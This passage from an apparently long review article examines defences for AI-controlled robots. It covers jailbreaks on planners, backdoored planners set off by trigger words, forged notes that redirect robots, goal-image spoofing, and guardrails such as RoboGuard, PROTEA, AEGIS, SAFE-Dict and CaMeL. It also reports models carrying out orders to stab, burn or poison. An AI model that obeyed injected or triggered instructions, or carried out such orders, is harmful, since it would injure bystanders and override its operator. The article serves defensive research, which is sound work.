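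*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Guardrails trained on the outcomes of actions in simulated driving, online shopping and AI-assistant tasks were better at both preventing harm and completing tasks than filters that only flag and block bad outputs. But the method needs a simulator that reliably reports harm and a fixed definition of safety.

### How closely do these systems match LeCun's proposal?

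The world action models in *JailWAM* predict future states, but the study treats them as policies that produce movements from the instruction and recent observations:

$$a_{t:t+H} \sim \mathcal{M}(o_{\le t}, s_{\le t}, \ell).$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ and $s_{\le t}$ are the camera images and robot states so far, and $\ell$ is the instruction. The formula does not compare alternative plans or penalize hurting someone, so such a model could predict a collision accurately and still cause it. Its failures show that prediction alone is not enough, and LeCun's proposal already implies this by adding guardrails.

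V-JEPA 2-AC, a model from Meta, is closer to his design. It learned from over a million hours of internet video and about 62 hours of robot video, and it plans by predicting the results of possible actions. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). People gave it goals as images, so a guest couldn't mislead it with words, but the cook couldn't use words to instruct it either. It also needs about 16 seconds to plan each action (*From Generation to Simulation*, 2026), which is long enough for a guest to walk into the pan's path.

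Goals given as images can also be attacked. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) made imperceptible changes to the goal image of LeWorldModel, another JEPA planner. Its success rate at pushing a T-shaped block fell from 87 to 32 percent. The paper didn't test the attack against any guardrail.

| System | Predicts outcomes | Searches for the best plan | Separate check for danger | Tested against manipulation through language |
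|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes, fixed | No |
| World action models in *JailWAM* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Filters against spills | Yes | No, they correct another controller's actions | Yes, learned | No |
| *SafePred* | Yes, in words | No | Yes, a language model applies a written policy | Yes, on web tasks |

None of these systems combines a learned world model, a search over plans and a fixed guardrail in a robot that takes spoken orders. Until someone builds and attacks such a robot, neither the failures in *JailWAM* nor the successful spill filters can show whether LeCun's claim is true.

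## Which kinds of grounding improve robustness?

Several defences use knowledge of the physical situation, and some of them reduce harm a great deal. The kitchen robot's planner could have learned in training that hot pans burn hands, or a separate temperature circuit, like the one described earlier, could keep the gripper closed whatever command the planner sends. Both defences rely on the same fact about pans, but only the planner takes the guest's words as input.

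One can write the two arrangements as

$$a \sim \pi(a \mid s, \ell) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

When a robot's model chooses an action $a$ using the state of the room $s$ and the words $\ell$, the words can change its choice even if training has grounded them well. If the set of permitted actions depends on the state alone, words can affect that set only indirectly, by altering the robot's record of the state or the rules that define the set. Most real defences still allow this kind of indirect influence.

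### From general rules to local constraints

A program can easily check a plan against a specific rule such as "do not enter room 3", but not against a general one such as "do not hurt anyone". However, the specific rule is useless in another building and may be wrong for another robot. A delivery robot should stay out of a construction site, for example, while a rescue robot may have to go in.

RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran, Alexander Robey and others at the University of Pennsylvania introduced in 2025, derives local rules from general ones. In the kitchen, it would work like this:

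1. **Rules.** Engineers write general safety rules in advance, for example that the robot must not give anyone an object that could injure them.
2. **Map.** The robot keeps a map of the objects and places it has found, such as a hot pan on the counter and a guest by the door.
3. **Constraints.** A language model separate from the planner receives the rules and the map. It works out which objects and places the rules apply to, and writes the result in temporal logic, a formal language for what may happen and when.
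4. **Check.** An ordinary algorithm compares the planner's plan with these constraints. If they conflict, it looks for a plan that obeys the constraints and stays as close as possible to what the user asked for.

The constraint for the pan could be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{give}(\text{pan}, \text{guest}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\neg$ means "not". Temporal logic can also express order, such as no pouring until there is a cup under the kettle.

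Under jailbreak attacks on the planner, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 percent to less than 2.5 percent, without reducing its performance on safe plans. It also worked against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to evade it.

The map alone can't explain this result, because the Jackal robot in the RoboPAIR experiment also had one. Once the robot was jailbroken, its planner used the map to find where it could do the most damage. RoboGuard adds a second model, which uses the map to write constraints but never receives the user's request. A user's role-play can still lead the planner to write a bad plan, but it doesn't reach the second model. RoboGuard also worked much better when this model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints.

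An attacker who can't argue with the constraints can look for harm they don't cover, or corrupt the map. If the planner is allowed to update the map from what people tell it, the guest can say the pan is cold, and the constraint no longer applies. Engineers could prevent this by letting only the thermometer update the pan's temperature in the map.

Apart from the work of writing rules, RoboGuard's main drawback is that the robot needs a map and a plan made of named steps. A single-network VLA outputs movements instead, so RoboGuard would have no plan to check against its constraints.

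### A judge that doesn't hear the instruction

Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) argue in *PROTEA* that formal rules take expertise to write and often don't carry over to new settings, so they have a language model judge plans without such rules.

Part of their motivation is an attack that better sensors would not expose, because it can work even when the robot sees its surroundings correctly and the speaker really is its operator. Someone who tampers with a planner before its owner installs it can plant a *backdoor*, so that the planner works normally until a chosen trigger word appears in an instruction. In the team's demonstration, a robot that was supposed to cut an apple cut a model of a human hand instead, as DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*.

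PROTEA first discards the objects that a plan doesn't involve. The judge then checks one action at a time, given the current state of the remaining objects and the previous actions. If the action looks harmless, another call to a language model predicts how it will change the objects, and the judge moves on to the next action. Tracking these changes matters when the harm builds up over several steps. For example, a plan might include pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup to a table and, much later, serving coffee in it. The judge doesn't receive the user's instruction, so trigger words and role-play don't reach it directly.

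To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful behaviours into 750 ordinary household plans, drawing on a set of 91 they wrote themselves. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with giving the judge the whole plan and the whole scene in a single call. In the table, *recall* is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and *precision* is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

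| Judge | Single call: recall | Single call: precision | PROTEA: recall | PROTEA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 90% | 92% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86% | 96% | 86% | 75% |
| Grok-3-mini | 96% | 93% | 95% | 69% |

For these models, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. Judging each step separately made them too quick to flag steps as dangerous. They flagged a robot for approaching a bin before it had thrown anything away, and labeled discarding clean towels dangerous when it was only wasteful.

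PROTEA did help three models that had missed more harmful plans with a single call. Llama 3.3 70B had caught 79 percent, Mixtral 53 percent and Phi-4 51 percent, and all three improved substantially, even on the hardest cases. Some of the gain came from removing irrelevant objects. A newer and stronger judge might need neither step, but the experiment didn't include one.

False alarms matter more in a real kitchen than in a test set, because nearly all real plans are harmless. Suppose a judge catches 95 percent of harmful plans and flags 10 percent of harmless ones, and that one plan in a thousand is harmful. In 100,000 plans, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. An operator who found that fewer than one alarm in a hundred was real would probably switch the judge off.

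The judges had the most trouble with plans that threw away keys, wallets or phones. One likely reason is that throwing out a phone is harmful only if its owner wants to keep it, which the scene may not show.

None of the test plans came from a planner with a backdoor, so the experiment shows that a judge can recognise many bad plans, but not how well it would catch those written by a backdoored planner. Every version of the judge received some description of the scene, so the results don't show how much knowing the scene helped. PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy, which would be false if the same attacker had tampered with both the planner and the judge.

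### Limits on movement

Engineers can also leave the plan alone and correct the robot's movements. One type of filter does this using a *control barrier function*, $h(x)$, which is positive when the robot is safe and falls to zero at the boundary of unsafe states. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) says such filters are fast to compute and interfere little with the original movement.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, put a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, around the model π0.5. At every step, it solves

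$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $u_{\text{VLA}}$ is the movement the model proposed, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which the safety margin changes. The filter picks the movement closest to the proposed one that doesn't shrink the margin too quickly. In AEGIS, $h$ is the distance between the gripper and an obstacle, and $\alpha(h) = 10h$. A gripper 5 centimetres from the obstacle may therefore approach it at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The limit falls to 0.1 metres per second at 1 centimetre and to zero at the edge.

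Hu and colleagues placed obstacles near the target or in the arm's path in 1,600 simulated episodes. Protecting the arm raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17 to 69 percent. Average task success also rose, from 58 to 68 percent, partly because the unprotected arm often knocked obstacles to where they blocked its task. But on long tasks, success fell from 54 to 46 percent.

Hu and colleagues explain that the filter can push the arm into positions that the VLA rarely saw in training, where the arm may behave erratically and never return to its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by training on more varied demonstrations. Correcting each movement separately also works poorly, because VLAs predict several movements at once. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) instead filters the whole sequence together, which let an arm go around a bottle and still finish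 its task.

Collisions still occurred in 31 percent of episodes with AEGIS, even though Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not collide. The proof assumes that the robot has identified the obstacle and measured its shape correctly, which it sometimes hadn't. It also covers only the gripper, so another part of the arm could still hit something.

An instruction can't change the inequality in the formula, but it can affect what counts as an obstacle. AEGIS has a VLM read the instruction, look at the scene and name the single most important obstacle, because a filter that avoided every object would also avoid the bowl the robot is supposed to pick up. If someone tells the kitchen robot to bring the pan to a guest, the VLM may classify the guest as the destination instead of an obstacle. An attacker might exploit this, though Hu and colleagues didn't test hostile instructions. Engineers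 could have the filter treat people as obstacles in every task, but then the robot couldn't hand things to people.

A distance limit also applies equally to hot and cold pans. *Your Model Already Knows* mentions a filter by Brunke and colleagues that adds constraints based on what the objects are. A filter like that could keep only hot pans away from people, as long as the robot could identify which pans were hot.

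### Building caution into the model

The defences so far sit outside the model that controls the robot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, change the model itself. They deliberately bring out unsafe behaviour in a VLA and then use reinforcement learning to discourage it. In outline, the training looks for

$$\max_\theta R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \le b,$$

where $R$ is the expected reward for completing tasks, $C$ is the expected cost of safety violations and $b$ is the highest cost that the developers accept. SafeVLA reduced the cost of violations by 84 percent on tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects, and it completed slightly more tasks.

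The limit applies to an average, so a model can satisfy it and still occasionally do something dangerous. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), training of this kind often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. ShieldVLA instead learns to estimate the region where the robot can still stay safe, and trains the model to pursue the task inside that region and recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, it reduced safety costs by an average of 57 percent and completed more tasks than SafeVLA.

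These figures cover accidents and unsafe behaviour during assigned tasks, not attempts to deceive the robot or make it change sides. The robot's caution is also in the same network that processes the user's words, so an attacker can try to talk the robot out of it. But this kind of caution needs no map or list of rules, and it adds no extra check while the robot is working.

*SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by putting an outside check on the model's internal activity. A vision-language model first lists concepts that appear in the robot's training scenes, such as bowls, knives and petrol. A language model then writes short instructions that mention each concept and gives the concept a danger score from 0 to 1. The researchers run these instructions through the robot's model and build a dictionary of the main direction in which the model's activity varies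 for each concept.

While the robot works, the method breaks down the model's current activity into entries from the dictionary and calculates

$$s(h) = \sum_i w_i\,|z_i|.$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, $z_i$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present in it, and $w_i$ is the concept's danger score. If the total exceeds a threshold, the method, which requires no retraining, weakens the most dangerous concepts by 60 percent and lets the model continue.

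| Test | Attack success without the dictionary | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Openly dangerous instructions, OpenVLA | 84.7% | 7.8% |
| Openly dangerous instructions, π0.5 | 86.3% | 9.1% |
| *BadRobot* attacks, Llama 3.2 Vision | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| *BadRobot* attacks, Qwen2-VL | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| RoboPAIR attacks, LLaVA | 50.3% | 19.5% |

On ordinary tasks, the dictionary lowered the success rates of OpenVLA and π0.5 by about 3 percentage points. In a different test, where hazards came up partway through a household task, it lowered the share of tasks completed from 67 to 59 percent. A written safety prompt lowered that share to 30 percent because the model refused too often.

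These results suggest that the models already represented the hazards in some form. Without intervention, π0.5 carried out most of the dangerous instructions, but a simple rule applied to its internal activity stopped nearly all of them. This resembles the robot experiments in which a model recognised a danger and went ahead anyway. But Wen and colleagues built the dictionary from sentences that name each concept, so its entries may respond more to the word "petrol" than to the sight of an unlabelled petrol can.

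The dictionary also covers only hazards that someone anticipated. A dictionary built for a different set of tasks reduced attack success from 73 to 28 percent, while one built for the task at hand reduced it to 11 percent. The score adds up concepts one at a time, with no separate term for combinations, so a stove and a cat may both score low even when the cat is on the stove. Finally, the attacker's words help produce the internal state that the method inspects, so cleverly disguising a request can lower its score. RoboPAIR's requests still succeeded about a fifth of the time.

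### The case for context-aware safety

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*) that robots need layered safeguards that take the situation into account. They start by contrasting robots with chatbots, whose developers can usually treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous wherever it comes from. With a robot, the same movement can be safe or dangerous. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water into a mug or onto a child's hand.

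If that is right, neither a filter that reads the instruction nor a limit on the movement can separate the safe act from the dangerous one, and the robot's control system has to take into account what is in the room. Hamed Hassani, one of the article's authors, adds in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". The team wants developers to give models explicit written rules, put checks at several stages of the system and train models on data about safety.

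The experiments with text filters and with matched safe and dangerous tasks support this starting point, but the contrast with chatbots seems too sharp. Whether a chatbot should explain the maximum dose of a drug may also depend on who is asking and why, and a robot may at least be able to look at its surroundings for this kind of context.

Attention to context also gives people a new way to manipulate a robot. If a robot follows the fixed rule "never hand over a pan", nothing a guest says about the temperature matters. The rule "hand over only cold pans" makes the robot more useful, but it is safe only if the robot can tell whether the pan is cold. A guest can try to get a hot pan by saying it is cold. So each time engineers make a rule depend on a fact, they also have to decide where the robot gets that fact, and a guest's word should not be enough.

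*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CORE that works out such rules as it goes, without a map made in advance. It can treat a crowded hallway differently from an empty one, or an emergency differently from a normal day. The team found that both the reasoning about context and the grounding of rules in particular places contributed to its performance. This is better evidence than the RoboGuard or PROTEA results that grounding itself helps, although the study tested whether the robot behaved suitably in unfamiliar places, not whether anyone could trick it. A system that infers its rules from the scene might relax them if a forged sign announced an emergency.

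*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* divides robot safety into physical safety of the action, good judgement about the situation, and conformity with what people intend and expect. Barrier functions mainly address physical safety, while RoboGuard, PROTEA and CORE also address judgement about the situation. Conformity with what people intend depends partly on which people the robot should listen to, and none of these systems determines that.

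### Separating orders from information

A forged note that sends a banana to the wrong basket would pass all of these safety checks because the action is harmless. To stop it, the robot needs to track where the instruction came from. Liu and colleagues argue that designers should make the origin and authority of information basic parts of a robot's architecture. They distinguish information from an authenticated user, the environment, the robot's memory, a software tool, a cloud service and another robot. A robot that labeled information by source could read a note on the counter without taking a goal from it.

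Developers of text-based systems have worked on this problem for several years. The simplest method is to train a model to rank its sources, as OpenAI does with its Chain of Command, but an attacker can still try to write in the operator's style.

StruQ, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley introduced in 2024, makes the boundary between the order and the outside material clearer by putting them in separate fields. It places reserved markers between the fields and deletes any copies of those markers from the outside material. The same network still reads both fields, but training teaches it to follow only instructions in the order field. This stops most handwritten injections, but attackers who use a program to optimise their text succeed much more often.

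CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, keeps untrusted material away from the model that plans the task. That model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't take actions, and it returns only the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. On AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for a system without the defence.

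In the kitchen, the planner would receive the cook's order and write the program "find the pan, take it to the sink". A second model would look at the counter and report the pan's position. Even if the second model read the note, it could not add "give the pan to the nearest person" to the program, because the program would accept only a position from it. Covering all text in the picture, as in the sorting-table experiment, is a cruder form of the same idea.

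This protection doesn't require a body, so a chatbot that reads email can use it too. It also doesn't establish that the information is true. If the program checks whether the pan is hot and the second model takes its answer from a false note, the planner will get a false answer from a correctly labelled source. Separation limits which inputs can direct the robot's actions, but the robot still needs a thermometer to check whether the pan is hot.

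Robots are harder to protect in this way than email assistants, because they often have to change their plans after seeing something unexpected. If the planner never sees the room, someone has to decide in advance which facts it may request. A single-network VLA has no obvious place for the boundary, because the same model processes both the camera image and the operator's words. Liu and colleagues list new ways to inspect such models among the field's open problems.

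The robot also has to recognise its operator. An order from a paired phone could carry a digital signature, which is much harder to forge than the wording of a note. Spoken orders are harder to authenticate because everyone in the kitchen uses the same microphone. One compromise is to let anyone stop the robot but only the operator give it a new task. But *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) shows that attackers can keep a robot from working by exploiting its readiness to follow safety instructions.

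### Which protection works against which attack?

The table below lists these defences alongside the kinds of grounding from earlier sections. "Supported" means an experiment found less manipulation of that kind, or fewer harmful actions on request, when the feature was present or stronger. "Contradicted" means systems with the feature still gave way and showed no general benefit from it, not that the feature made them worse. "Untested" means no direct experiment has settled the matter, even if the design makes the answer easy to guess.

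Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding, and most of the table's rows cover the sensorimotor kind. RoboGuard's map is closer to epistemic grounding, and asking a speaker to clarify an order is communicative grounding. Referential grounding has no row of its own because experimenters have not varied it separately from the other kinds.

The willingness column also reflects a recent test of plain dangerous orders, in which the research group Robocurve put GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the VLA MolmoAct2 in control of real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

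| Kind of grounding or check | Where it is | Belief | Authority | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words tied to images (VLMs) | Inside the model | Supported, weakly: clearer images help, but many models still follow false text | Contradicted: notes in the scene redirect planners | Contradicted: no general gain in refusals |
| Words tied to movement (VLAs) | Inside | Untested | Untested | Contradicted: dangerous tasks succeed about as often as safe ones |
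| Bodily needs and signals | Inside | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Asking the speaker to clarify | Inside | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Predicting outcomes, without a separate check | Inside | Untested | Untested | Contradicted: jailbreaks work on world action models |
| Predicting outcomes, with a separate veto | Outside | Untested | Supported, on web tasks | Untested under attack |
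| Affordances and success feedback | Outside the language model | Untested | Untested | Contradicted: feasible harmful tasks go ahead |
| Safety training, including demonstrations of refusal | Inside | Untested | Untested | Supported, for plain dangerous orders |
| Concept dictionary (SAFE-Dict) | Outside, but reads activity that words influence | Untested | Untested | Supported |
| Rules applied to a map (RoboGuard) | Outside | Untested | Untested | Supported, including under adaptive attack |
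| Plan judge (PROTEA) | Outside | Untested | Untested | Supported, for harmful steps that experimenters inserted |
| Limits on movement (AEGIS) | Outside, but words help to choose the obstacle | Untested | Untested | Untested: fewer collisions, but no hostile orders |
| Ranking sources or separating orders from data | Inside for ranking, outside for separation | Contradicted: a false report still misled GPT-4o when told to ignore text | Supported | Untested |
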